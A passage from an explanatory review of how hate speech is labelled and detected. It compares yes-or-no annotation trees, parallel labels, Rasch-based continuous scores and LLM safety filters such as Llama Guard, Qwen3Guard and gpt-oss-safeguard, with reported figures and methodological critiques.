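Replacing the exceptions with a sentence about implicit hate raised Mistral's score by nearly eight points but hardly affected the other two models. On *Learning from the Worst*, the same change raised Mistral's score from 0.530 to 0.622. Llama 3 tended to flag too much, and giving it a definition made it miss less hate but flag more harmless sentences. Mistral tended to miss hate, and a definition reduced its false alarms.

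These scores measure only indirectly how well the models followed each definition, because the gold labels stayed the same and a model that correctly applied a different definition would lose points. But HateCheck's own definition should match its labels, and Llama 3 scored 0.767 with that definition and 0.848 with none. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had seen HateCheck in training. Newer models do much better on HateCheck, but the experiment is a reason to be careful about assuming that a model will apply a definition in a prompt like a formula. A builder could instead ask a model about target, motive and content separately and compute the verdict from the answers, though the study didn't test this.

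### Specific labels for antisemitic incidents

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, July 2026) makes a broader claim for detailed labels. It uses short reports of events instead of posts. Its main dataset has 4,410 reports from the AMCHA Initiative, which tracks antisemitism on American campuses. AMCHA gives each incident one of two broad categories, "targeting" Jewish students and staff or antisemitic "expression", and one or more specific types, such as assault, bullying or historical tropes.

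OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, recognised about 94% of these incidents as antisemitic and wrongly flagged none of the artificial reports of events such as Passover meals. It did worse on real news. In a sample of 224 articles from student newspapers, 19 described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o found 10 of them and wrongly flagged 27 other articles.

It did surprisingly badly on the two broad categories. Its weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, was between 0.36 and 0.41, while always answering "targeting" would score about 0.75. It did better on the specific types, scoring up to 0.67 on those about speech and 0.66 on those about actions. Definitions helped most with the speech types, and labelled examples with the action types.

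Part of the problem with the broad categories is a rule that the prompts didn't explain. AMCHA labels an incident "targeting" if it fits both categories, and treats genocidal imagery as targeting. Given definitions, GPT-4o correctly labelled a swastika on a fence as genocidal and historical, but chose "expression" as the category. A program that derived the category from the types would have corrected this. It would also have made another answer's category wrong, because GPT-4o had chosen the right category but wrongly added "denigration", a type of targeting. Halevy and colleagues don't report trying such a program, but their data would allow the comparison.

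They also argue that specific labels reduce subjectivity, because annotators interpret words like "harmful" and "hateful" differently. They support this with three citations to earlier work, none of it about antisemitism, judging by the titles. They report no agreement figures of their own. AMCHA's staff had already labelled the incidents, and the annotators of the newspaper articles chose their labels by consensus.

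The researchers did reduce controversy in another way, by leaving out AMCHA's three types about hostility to Israel and keeping those that two rival definitions of antisemitism both accept. They could do this because AMCHA had recorded the types separately. Leaving those types out removed disputed cases but did not get people to agree about them.

The agreement figures from the EU dataset suggest that a label also needs to be concrete. "Incites violence" and "incites hatred" are equally specific, yet the two laypeople reached a kappa of 0.56 for violence and 0.11 for hatred. The value for hatred is unreliable because only 14 posts ended up with that label, but the difference makes sense because annotators can usually point to the words that call for violence, whereas incitement to hatred depends on what the author intended and how readers might react.

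## Separate labels and continuous scores in place of a first yes-or-no question

The MaNeCo scheme puts the verdict last, but it is still a decision tree. Parallel labels remove the tree by having annotators answer every question for every post, but only 7 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed use them. Another option is to combine the answers into a continuous score, which measures how hateful a post is instead of whether it is hateful.

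### Rude tone and intolerant content

Communication researchers distinguish incivility, a rude tone that includes swearing, insults and dismissive remarks, from intolerance, which is content that denies people rights or equal standing. Post B ("Mark, you are an idiot") is uncivil but not intolerant, while Post C ("Women should not be allowed to vote") is intolerant but civil in tone. If the first yes-or-no question is about offensiveness, annotators may flag B and miss C, and if it is about hate, they may do the reverse. Two separate labels record both incivility and intolerance.

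The distinction matters because rudeness and intolerance may do different kinds of harm. Vaccari, Theocharis and Tromble point out that research on incivility has focused on rude or vulgar content, which people don't necessarily see as incompatible with political discussion. Two people can swear at each other about taxes and still be debating, while someone who wants to take away women's right to vote is trying to exclude them from political debate.

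### Six labels for tweets about immigration

*It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022) applied this distinction to 40,136 American and British tweets about immigration. Annotators could give a tweet any combination of six labels, or none.

| Label | Kind | Tweets | Share of all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | Incivility | 6,743 | 17% |
| Insults | Incivility | 5,040 | 13% |
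| Profanity | Incivility | 4,074 | 10% |
| Character assassination | Incivility | 3,436 | 9% |
| Discrimination | Intolerance | 10,437 | 26% |
| Hostility | Intolerance | 2,699 | 7% |
| No label | | 22,007 | 55% |

The 18,129 tweets with at least one label average 1.8 labels each. One tweet, which complains about "illegals" voting for handouts and calls liberals frauds, has five of the six labels. The scheme has no question about targets, though, so the labels don't show that the tweet attacks two groups.

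"Hostility" began as four labels, including dehumanisation and serious threats, but the team merged them because each had too few tweets to train a classifier. Separate labels avoid the losses caused by a first yes-or-no question, but rare kinds of hate can still have too few examples.

Bianchi and colleagues argue that detailed labels also improve detection. To test their models on yes-or-no datasets, they counted a tweet as hateful if a model predicted discrimination, hostility or intolerance in general. On HatEval, the collection of tweets about women and immigrants, their models had macro-F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.52 for an earlier model trained on HatEval itself. On HateCheck's sentences about immigrants, their best model only matched an earlier classifier, and both had an accuracy of 0.71.

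The gain on HatEval may not come from the separate labels. The models also learned from different tweets, which other annotators had labelled by another method. Ten trained students discussed every disagreement until they agreed. A fair test would merge the six labels into one yes-or-no label, train a second model on the same tweets, and compare the two. Without that comparison, the results show only that separate labels can produce a competitive hate detector.

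Bianchi and colleagues also ran two existing detectors on their tweets. Both detected discrimination fairly well but had low F1 scores for hostility, so they concluded that the detectors don't capture the stronger kinds of harmful speech. The low scores don't show this, because even a detector that flagged every intolerant tweet and nothing else would have a low F1 for hostility. It would find all 2,699 hostile tweets but also flag the discriminatory ones, so its precision for hostility would be between 21% and 26%, and its F1 only 0.34 to 0.41. Recall would have been a better measure of whether the detectors missed hostile tweets.

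### Memes that already had a yes-or-no label

In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label on the same material. They took a random sample of 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, a 2020 benchmark whose creators had labelled each meme as hateful or not. The creators decided against a separate offensive class because they found the boundary "murky".

Two experts and a trained non-expert labelled the sample for three kinds of incivility and nine kinds of intolerance, and the majority vote decided each label. The experts agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance), but their agreement with the third annotator was only 0.37 to 0.42. The final labels therefore mostly reflect the experts' reading, since the third vote mattered only when the experts disagreed.

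The table shows how often the two properties occurred together, and where the four test posts would probably go.

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | 50% (post D) | 6% (post C) |
| **Uncivil** | 13% (posts A and B) | 31% |

Five in six intolerant memes are also uncivil, so a detector that responded only to tone would find most of them but miss the 6% that resemble C. The scheme counts swearing as uncivil even when it has no target, so posts A and B share a cell. The more detailed labels separate them into "vulgar" for A and "attack" for B.

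The original hateful label mostly follows intolerance. The two match for 89% of memes, compared with 80% for hatefulness and incivility. But the match varies between kinds of intolerance:

| Kind of content | Memes | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | 208 | 92% |
| Gender and sexual intolerance | 153 | 92% |
| Religious intolerance | 186 | 91% |
| Violent threats | 40 | 85% |
| Political intolerance | 63 | 35% |
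| Attacks on individuals or groups | 106 | 91% |
| Vulgar language or images | 537 | 60% |
| Aspersions on groups or institutions | 45 | 56% |
| Civil | 1,140 | 10% |
| Tolerant | 1,278 | 8% |

Political intolerance means rejecting opposing views as illegitimate or calling for the elimination of political actors. Of the memes that show it, 35% are labelled hateful, the same share as in the whole sample. This is consistent with the benchmark's definition of hate, which doesn't list political views among the protected characteristics. The memes labelled not hateful therefore include some that attack political opponents.

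The category "threats to individual rights", which covers claims that some groups don't have equal rights, fits Post C exactly. Annotators chose it 56 times, but only six memes ended up in it, all labelled hateful. Six memes with up to three votes each account for at most 18 of those votes, so at least 38 were lone votes that the majority rule discarded. The annotators evidently found it hard to agree on what counts as a threat to rights.

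### What the odds ratios add

The percentages in the table don't separate the effects of different kinds of content, because a vulgar meme may be labelled hateful for its racism. Herrmann and colleagues therefore used a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each kind of content while holding the others constant and gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of a hateful label are the number of memes labelled hateful divided by the number of other memes, and an odds ratio of 2 means that a kind of content doubles those odds.

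In the regression, kinds of intolerance generally had much larger odds ratios than kinds of incivility. Racism, offensive stereotypes and ableism (prejudice against disabled people) were the strongest predictors of a hateful label. Attacks and vulgarity had moderate effects, and aspersions had no significant effect. The estimated share of civil, tolerant memes with a hateful label was about 1.4%.

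The odds ratios calculated from the table, without adjusting for other content, are about 28 for racism, 4 for vulgarity and 1 for political intolerance. The ratio for vulgarity is probably too high as an estimate of its own effect, because so many uncivil memes are also intolerant.

### Did the new labels improve the models?

Herrmann and colleagues trained two small open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, on each set of labels. The models made different errors:

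| Model | Label in training and testing | Harmless memes flagged | Harmful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 1% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 4% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 9% | 36% |

A filter that misses three quarters of hateful memes isn't much use, so the reduction in misses is welcome. But "harmful" means something different in each pair of rows, and developers can often reduce misses by lowering the threshold for flagging a meme. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was given definitions but no training for the task, missed 17% of hateful memes and flagged 22% of the others. Its error rates on intolerance were almost the same. So a yes-or-no hate label doesn't have to produce a heavy bias towards misses.

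Training on both sets of labels at once is a better test, because the task is still to detect hateful memes. With joint training, LLaVA's weighted F1 on that task rose from 0.67 to 0.75, and Qwen's from 0.74 to 0.81. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that joint training consistently improves performance on hatefulness, incivility and intolerance.

The repeated runs support a narrower conclusion, that the extra labels probably helped LLaVA detect hateful memes but their other effects are uncertain. Over five runs on a separate set of memes, LLaVA's average accuracy on hatefulness rose from 0.64 to 0.73, while its accuracy on intolerance fell slightly. Qwen's accuracy on hatefulness rose by only three points and its accuracy on intolerance fell from 0.76 to 0.69, but its scores varied so much between runs that neither change means much.

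### Five questions without a gate

The dataset by Ousidhoum and colleagues has a wider range of parallel questions:

- **Directness:** does the tweet name its target openly, or is the target harder to identify, for example because of a metaphor or joke?
- **Hostility:** is it abusive, hateful, offensive, disrespectful, fearful out of ignorance, or normal? A tweet can have several of these labels.
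- **Target attribute:** does it attack people for their origin, gender, sexual orientation, religion, disability, or something else?
- **Target group:** which of 16 groups does it attack, such as women or refugees? Annotators could also choose a single individual.
- **The annotator's feeling:** does the tweet cause disgust, shock, anger, sadness, fear, confusion or indifference?

Post C would be labelled direct, probably hateful or disrespectful, and aimed at women because of their gender. A French tweet in the dataset suggests birth control for Africa. Annotators labelled it indirect, fearful, and aimed at people of African descent because of their origin, and they reported feeling indifferent to it. A yes-or-no label couldn't record that a tweet attacks a group but provokes no strong reaction in its readers.

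The questions about targets have no "none" option, so an annotator would have to choose "other" for post A, which complains about a train. "Other" also covers attacks on social classes or political groups. Anyone who removes the root question therefore needs to add a "doesn't apply" option to each remaining question.

The hostility labels also contain apparent contradictions. Of the 1,359 English tweets labelled "normal", 698 (an eighth of the English dataset) also have at least one hostile label. Five people labelled each tweet, and two votes could be enough for a label, so most of these cases probably reflect disagreement between annotators. A tree would have hidden this disagreement by forcing a choice between normal and hostile.

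Training classifiers on several of these labels together helped only a little. Training on target attributes as well as hostility raised the macro-F1 for hostility by 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the language. Training on all five questions in all three languages brought no large improvement. Annotator agreement was low on this dataset, so the labels themselves may have limited what any classifier could learn.

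### Ten questions that produce one score

Separate labels don't show which of two posts is worse. Bhandari argues that a continuous scale can record finer differences and handle borderline posts better. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built such a scale for the Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley. Their paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, compares yes-or-no detection to a weather forecast that can only predict "hot" or "cold".

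The project collected about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and usually had four people label each one. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, mostly on five-point scales such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a statistical model combined the answers into a score. The model also estimated each question's difficulty, which is how hateful a comment has to be before people tend to choose answers that indicate more hate.

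| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the sentiment negative? | −2.62 |
| Is it disrespectful to the group? | −2.26 |
| Does it attack or defend the group? | −1.10 |
| Is it insulting? | −0.94 |
| Does it call the group inferior? | −0.51 |
| Does it dehumanise the group? | 0.61 |
| Is it humiliating? | 0.63 |
| Is it hate speech (yes, no or unclear)? | 0.86 |
| Does it call for violence? | 2.22 |
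| Does it call for mass killing? | 3.11 |

The scheme does have one gate. After the question about sentiment, annotators recorded whether the comment was about anyone's race, religion, gender or similar characteristic. If it wasn't, they skipped eight of the ten questions and answered only the ones about sentiment and hate speech. Posts A and B would get only those two answers, while C and D would get all ten. This is close to the compromise of asking about the target first.

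### How the Rasch model works

The project used a Rasch model, a method that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests. In an exam, a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here, comments take the place of students, and more hateful answers take the place of correct ones. The model also allows for differences between annotators:

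log(P(answer *k*) / P(answer *k* − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

- θ (theta) is the comment's hate score.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the question.
- α (alpha) is the annotator's "severity".
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of choosing answer *k* instead of the next milder one.

The word "severity" is confusing because annotators with a higher severity (α) have a higher threshold for hate speech, so they are less likely to call a comment hateful (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*).

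Suppose post C has a score of 1.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each question has only two answers, yes and no, and that τ is 0. The chance of a "yes" is then 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ − α)). For an average annotator (α = 0) answering the hate speech question, this is 1 / (1 + e^−0.14), or 53%. The same formula gives the other values.

| Question | Quick to see hate (α = −1) | Average (α = 0) | Slow to see hate (α = 1) |
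|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting? | 95% | 87% | 72% |
| Hate speech? | 76% | 53% | 30% |
| Calls for violence? | 45% | 23% | 10% |

In practice, the model estimates the score from the answers. If half of a panel of average annotators call a comment hate speech, its estimated score is 0.86, which is the difficulty of the question. If half of a panel with α = 1 do so, the score is 1.86, because these annotators need a more hateful comment before they say yes. A soft label would be 0.5 in both cases.

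The adjustment gives each annotator a single severity value, so it can't represent someone who is quick to see racism but slow to see sexism. Severity is also relative to the other annotators, all of whom were in the United States. If nearly all of them overlook a coded insult, no adjustment can recover it. The project tried to prevent this by underlining known slurs and showing an explanation when an annotator pointed at one.

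### Where comments fall on the scale

Kennedy and colleagues wrote down eight levels of speech in advance and chose example comments for each. The table describes one comment per level.

| Intended level | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Genocidal | Wants every member of an ethnic group in Los Angeles deported or killed | 2.69 |
| Violence | Threatens to hang someone, using a racial slur | 2.55 |
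| Dehumanisation | Calls members of an ethnic group cockroaches | 1.51 |
| Hostility | Tells a "useless immigrant" to learn the language | 1.18 |
| Bias | Implies that being Arab explains people's behaviour | 0.90 |
| Neutral | Tells someone to get a job and be a better person | −0.50 |
| Counter-speech | Disputes the danger that Muslims pose to Americans | −0.82 |
| Supportive | A bisexual person offers to listen to a friend | −2.99 |

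The order is sensible, but the scale doesn't separate all the levels clearly. Average scores were similar for genocidal and violent comments, and for dehumanising and hostile ones. Kennedy and colleagues suggest merging each pair.

People will call a comment disrespectful or insulting well before they call it hate speech, so a root question about hate would put many of those milder comments in the negative class. The share of annotators who answered "yes" to the hate speech question explained only 36% of the variation in the final scores. Some of the unexplained variation is to be expected, because a typical comment had only four answers to that question but up to 40 in total. Asking more people the question would probably have reduced it.

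Classifiers could predict the scores of new comments fairly well. The best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.84 with the real scores, compared with 0.66 for Perspective's toxicity score, which measures something different. Predicting the ten answers first gave similar results to predicting the score directly, and it lets a moderator see which answers led to a high score.

### What a single score hides

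In a Rasch model, the score depends on the total of the answers, not on which questions they came from. Suppose the same annotators rate two comments about women. They rate one as very insulting but neutral about women's status, and the other as polite but clearly presenting women as inferior. If the totals are equal, the two comments get the same score, even though the first is uncivil and the second is intolerant.

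Post D, which condemns a sexist remark, has a similar problem. Annotators would probably call its sentiment negative but say that it defends women, so its score could be near the middle of the scale, with neutral comments. In the table, the counter-speech comment scores much closer to the neutral comment than to the supportive one. Kennedy and colleagues originally placed counter-speech at the far end of the scale, beyond supportive speech, but Sachdeva and colleagues later placed it next to neutral speech.

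These losses are avoidable because the public dataset includes each annotator's answers as well as the score. A researcher looking for posts like D could search for comments that annotators marked as defending a group.

### The cost of asking more

Annotators took a median of 49 minutes to label 26 comments and answer some questions about themselves, or nearly two minutes per comment. A yes-or-no question might take 15 seconds, including reading the comment. Paying 11,143 people $7 each comes to about $78,000. The team removed unreliable annotators, which reduced the public version from the original 50,000 comments to 39,565, so each usable comment cost about $2.

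Some of those annotators may have been avoiding work. Each annotator's 26 comments included six that Kennedy and colleagues knew referred to a group. When the team plotted how many comments each person reported as referring to a group, they found two peaks, one at 19 comments and the other at one. People at the lower peak must have answered "none" for at least five of the six known cases, and each "none" let them skip eight questions.

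Survey research on filter questions would predict this pattern, and it comes from a real hate speech task. Carelessness or a misunderstanding could also explain it, since the team didn't test a version in which choosing "none" saved no work. The team removed everyone who reported a group in fewer than 20% of comments and people whose answers fitted the model badly, 24% of the annotators in total. Builders who use a root question could include known cases in the same way.

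Parallel questions remove this incentive only if annotators must answer all of them, and the layout still matters. Herrmann and colleagues cite the experiment with five layouts as evidence that agreement is highest when annotators judge tone and content at the same time. But Kern and colleagues found no clearly best layout.

Contradictory answers are less of a problem for the Rasch model than for a simple set of labels. The model gives a very low probability to someone saying that a comment calls for mass killing but isn't disrespectful. Annotators who often give such answers will fit the model badly, which helps the team identify careless ones. The same check could also penalise a careful annotator with an unusual but consistent view of hate.

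### Someone still has to choose a threshold

A moderator who uses a continuous score still has to choose a threshold for removing posts. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* suggests treating scores above 0.5 as approximately hate speech, scores below −1 as counter-speech or supportive speech, and everything between as neutral or ambiguous. The comment about Arabs in the table counts as hate speech with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 1.

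The platform therefore still makes a yes-or-no decision, but at the end, where it is easier to change. It could remove comments above 2, show a warning on those between 1 and 2, and later move either limit without anyone rereading the comments. A rule that used only the score would treat a mild threat and a vicious insult alike if their totals matched, so the platform could also base some decisions on individual answers, for example by sending every apparent call for violence to a human moderator whatever its score.

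## Safety filters for language models: safe or unsafe, then the category

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model as a filter to check what users write and what the chatbot replies. These filters look for hate along with other harmful content, such as instructions for making weapons. Their first question, whether the text is safe, is therefore broader than any in the earlier schemes. Many filters name a category only when they label the text unsafe.

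### Llama Guard answers in one line or two

Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-copied example. It is a language model trained to read a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then write "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. It stops after "safe", just as an annotator stops after answering "no" to the first question in a labelling tree.

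The training data has the same structure. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts, and 7,228 of them (52%) are labelled only "safe". For some training examples, the team also deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". "Safe" therefore means only that a text violates none of the listed categories. If the list contained only weapons, "safe" would be the correct answer for post C, the call to deny women the vote.

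Llama Guard's definition of hate has changed between versions. The 2023 model had a joint category for violence and hate, which included statements that advocate discrimination, contain slurs or voice hateful sentiments against people because of characteristics such as race or gender. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card has a separate category for hate, covering responses that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", and lists 11 such characteristics, including caste and serious disease. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of the next version's card, has the same wording. But Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which gives developer instructions for that version, describes the category as content that is hateful toward people with protected characteristics, and also includes content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes".

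Post C clearly fits the 2023 definition because it advocates discrimination. Under the later model cards, it counts only if denying women the vote demeans them. Post B, the insult to Mark, fits no category in any version, so the correct answer is "safe". The late train (A) and the protest against a sexist remark (D) are also "safe". Llama Guard therefore puts the same three posts in the negative class as the simple tree in the first section does.

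According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how filters treat reclaimed slurs, WildGuard's category for toxic language and hate speech has no definition. Google's ShieldGemma explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups, so it is unclear how it should treat a reclaimed slur.

### Reading a score from the first word

A language model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single unit in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a score. Suppose post C scores 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter lets C through. If a developer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the filter flags C without any retraining of the model.

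This score covers all the listed categories together. A developer can get a score for hate alone by listing only that category and reading the first word again, but scoring 14 categories this way takes 14 runs. Inan and colleagues used this method to test each category and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For violence and hate, Llama Guard reached 0.857 on prompts and 0.835 on responses, compared with 0.666 and 0.725 for OpenAI's moderation service. Llama Guard had an advantage because the test labels followed Meta's own definitions, but the team made the test easier for its competitors by leaving out texts that violated only other categories.

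Adjusting the threshold works less well for newer models that write out their reasoning before the verdict. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) found in *Iris Content Guard* that these models' verdict probabilities cluster near 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning has already settled the answer. This makes the probabilities of little use for adjusting a filter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 0.885 on harmful requests with its ordinary verdicts, but it caught only 46.6% of them when the team raised its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests.

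### How Qwen3Guard's developers found borderline texts

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. A text is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context, or if people running different applications might disagree about it.

The developers had few examples of this middle level, so they created the labels from texts already marked safe or unsafe. They had noticed that a model trained on a larger share of safe examples became more permissive. This suggested a procedure:

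1. Split the training data into halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A with different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one is strict and the other is loose.
3. Run both models on B, and label a text "controversial" if they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

(The report says that the strict model had extra safe examples, which contradicts the team's own observation. The two mixtures are probably the wrong way round in the text.)

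A larger model then helped to correct errors in the labels. But the procedure measures only whether two models disagree about a text, not whether people do. A joke that is obvious to readers could become "controversial" because it confuses one of the models, while a text that bitterly divides people stays "unsafe" if both models learned to flag it. EXIST's soft labels measure human disagreement much more directly, though collecting six people's votes on each of Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training examples would be very expensive.

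The middle level also doesn't separate hate from other abuse. Qwen3Guard's category "Unethical Acts" covers hate speech, discrimination, insults, offensive language, harassment and some misinformation. The table shows how the written definitions seem to apply to the four posts, though the models might label the posts differently.

| Post | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| A (train) | Safe | Safe, or controversial for offensive language |
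| B (Mark) | Safe | Controversial or unsafe, Unethical Acts |
| C (vote) | Unsafe, Hate, if it demeans women | Controversial or unsafe, Unethical Acts |
| D (sister) | Safe | Safe |

Qwen3Guard would probably catch the insult to Mark, but a developer couldn't tell from the category whether the text was an insult or a call to take away women's rights.

### Strict and loose readings of the same answer

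Users choose whether to treat the middle level, "controversial", as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading). Neither reading requires running the model again. The table gives F1 scores for prompts on two public test sets, Aegis and OpenAI's moderation set, and the average over all seven English sets in the report. The averages for the two readings are calculated from the report's scores.

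| Filter | Aegis | OpenAI's set | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.914 | 0.688 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.760 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better reading for each set | 0.914 | 0.813 | 0.900 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.903 | 0.741 | 0.870 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.894 | 0.721 | 0.858 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.703 | 0.821 | 0.704 |

Aegis's labels are strict and OpenAI's are permissive, so no fixed treatment of borderline texts suits both sets. When the user switches to the loose reading, the same model gains 12.5 points on one set and loses 15.4 on the other. WildGuard beats ShieldGemma by 19 points on Aegis but loses to it by 10 on OpenAI's set. Either result alone would mislead a reader about which filter is better at detecting harm in general.

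Ovalle and colleagues found further evidence of this mismatch by having two language models compare the labels in ten public test sets with their own written policy. Both models judged that the original label conflicted with the policy for about 16% of items.

Qwen Team's headline average of 0.900 uses whichever reading scored higher on each set. With a single reading throughout, Qwen3Guard's average is slightly below PolyGuard's, though for chatbot responses it beats all the other filters in the report with either reading. A user who knows how strict a policy should be can legitimately choose the better reading, but the other filters were scored with only one reading each. Llama Guard, for example, could have been given a second threshold on its first-word score.

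The team also trained a smaller version of Qwen3Guard with and without the middle level. The version without it averaged 0.858 on the seven sets, while the version with it averaged 0.856 under the strict reading and 0.851 under the loose one. The extra level therefore didn't make the model more accurate on average. It let users move the boundary, which is valuable, but a two-level model with an adjustable threshold might also allow that.

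For abusive language, the choice of reading can matter even more. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages, switching from strict to loose lowered the 8B model's F1 from 0.921 to 0.748 in English and from 0.884 to 0.435 in Arabic. If the loose reading is at least as precise as the strict one, it catches only about three in ten of the toxic Arabic prompts. "Controversial" therefore contains most of what the strict reading catches here, rather than just a few difficult cases.

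*OpenGuardrails* (2025) criticises Qwen3Guard because users can't choose between the strict and loose readings separately for each category. The rival system it presents lets users choose the categories and a threshold with every request. The criticism is partly unfair, because a program could combine Qwen3Guard's level with its category and treat "controversial" as unsafe only for Unethical Acts. But the program couldn't apply the strict reading to hate and the loose one to insults, because both are in that category.

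### Filters that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that classifies text under a policy the developer supplies along with the text, instead of a built-in list of categories. The model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a conclusion. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy against discussions of cheating. Llama Guard already accepted rewritten categories in 2023, but its developers had trained it on one particular set, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow whatever policy it receives.

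In principle, this removes the need to begin with a yes-or-no question. A developer could write a policy that asks for three separate answers: whether a post mentions a group, whether its author demeans anyone and whether it quotes somebody else. OpenAI notes that developers can also use the model to label content for purposes other than safety.

People often put the binary question back into the prompt. The policy prompt in *CourtGuard* (2026) ends with label 1 for a violation and 0 for none. A sample policy from UC San Diego returns a category only when there is a violation, which is Llama Guard's tree in a different format. Mozilla.ai's software for running the model, described in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, adds an instruction to finish with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". DynaGuard, another filter that takes a list of rules, ends with "PASS" or "FAIL", according to the prompt in *SafePyramid* (2026).

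A written policy can just as easily have more than two classes. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) uses three for posts from HateXplain: hate speech, offensive and normal. Its offensive class includes swearing about situations, so A and B would be offensive, C would be hate speech and D should be normal. The system reached a macro-F1 of 0.684 with an added set of detailed rules, which a language model had helped to learn from examples. That score is far from perfect, but the labels preserve a distinction that "violation or not" would remove.

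Even if they keep the binary question, developers still benefit from being able to reword it, because they can run the negative class through the filter again under a new policy. This takes some computing time, and the model may not apply the new wording as intended, as the experiments with changed definitions showed.

### Several policies at once

OpenAI tested something close to parallel labels in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). It gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and the general-purpose model GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%.

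The measure is strict, which makes these figures look poor. If errors are independent, 46.3% corresponds to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't tell how well the model handled each one. A developer who needs a reliable answer about one kind of content might still do better running each policy separately.

Comparing such a model with other filters is also difficult. *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply its own policy to test gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no default. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard reaches an F1 of 0.829 on OpenAI's moderation set, slightly above Qwen3Guard under the loose reading, but OpenAI tested it with internal policies. Part of the score may come from having a policy that matches the labels.

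OpenAI also acknowledges that the model is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs small classifiers to find relevant content, then an internal version of the reasoning model sorts that content into detailed categories. Because this is a cascade, OpenAI sets the first classifiers to catch as much as possible. But the root question is whether the content concerns the subject, not whether it is harmful. For hate, the equivalent first question would be whether a post mentions a social group, which would send both C and D to the more careful model.

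### Few separate results for hate

Many evaluations report only an average over all kinds of harm. The model card for Llama Guard 4 gives a recall of 69% for English responses, with false alarms on 11% of safe ones, but no separate result for hate. OpenAI's report has figures for hate, but they measure whether gpt-oss-safeguard writes hateful content when used as a chatbot, not whether it recognises hate.

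In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 filters and general-purpose models on 11 categories of harm, including hate speech, with 100 prompts in each. The best specialised filters and the best general-purpose models both detected 93% to 96% of harmful content. This overall rate is a poor guide to how well a filter detects hate speech, because a filter that missed half of the hateful prompts but caught everything else would still detect 95% of the harmful ones. The test also excluded borderline cases, so it can't show how the filters handle posts like C or D.

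The test of chatbot responses excludes hate speech. Most of the hateful prompts are statements rather than requests, and chatbots tend to go along with them without adding anything new that is harmful.

### Removing the first question from the output

Newer filters offer finer categories or drop the initial verdict. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a default policy with 8 broad areas, 27 categories and more than 80 types of risk. Users can replace this policy with their own rules. "Benign content" is one of the 8 areas, as are sexual content and cybersecurity.

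Iris Content Guard gives every text 14 separate scores, one for each category of harm, without first deciding whether the text is safe. By default, it flags a text if any score reaches 0.5, so the yes-or-no answer comes last. Developers can set a different threshold for each category. Ovalle and colleagues tested Iris, their own filter, against others, allowing each to flag at most 5% of safe requests. Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests, and the next best filter caught 66.1%. However, they had designed both the test and the policy. On public test sets that they had filtered to match their policy, the best reasoning model did slightly better than Iris.

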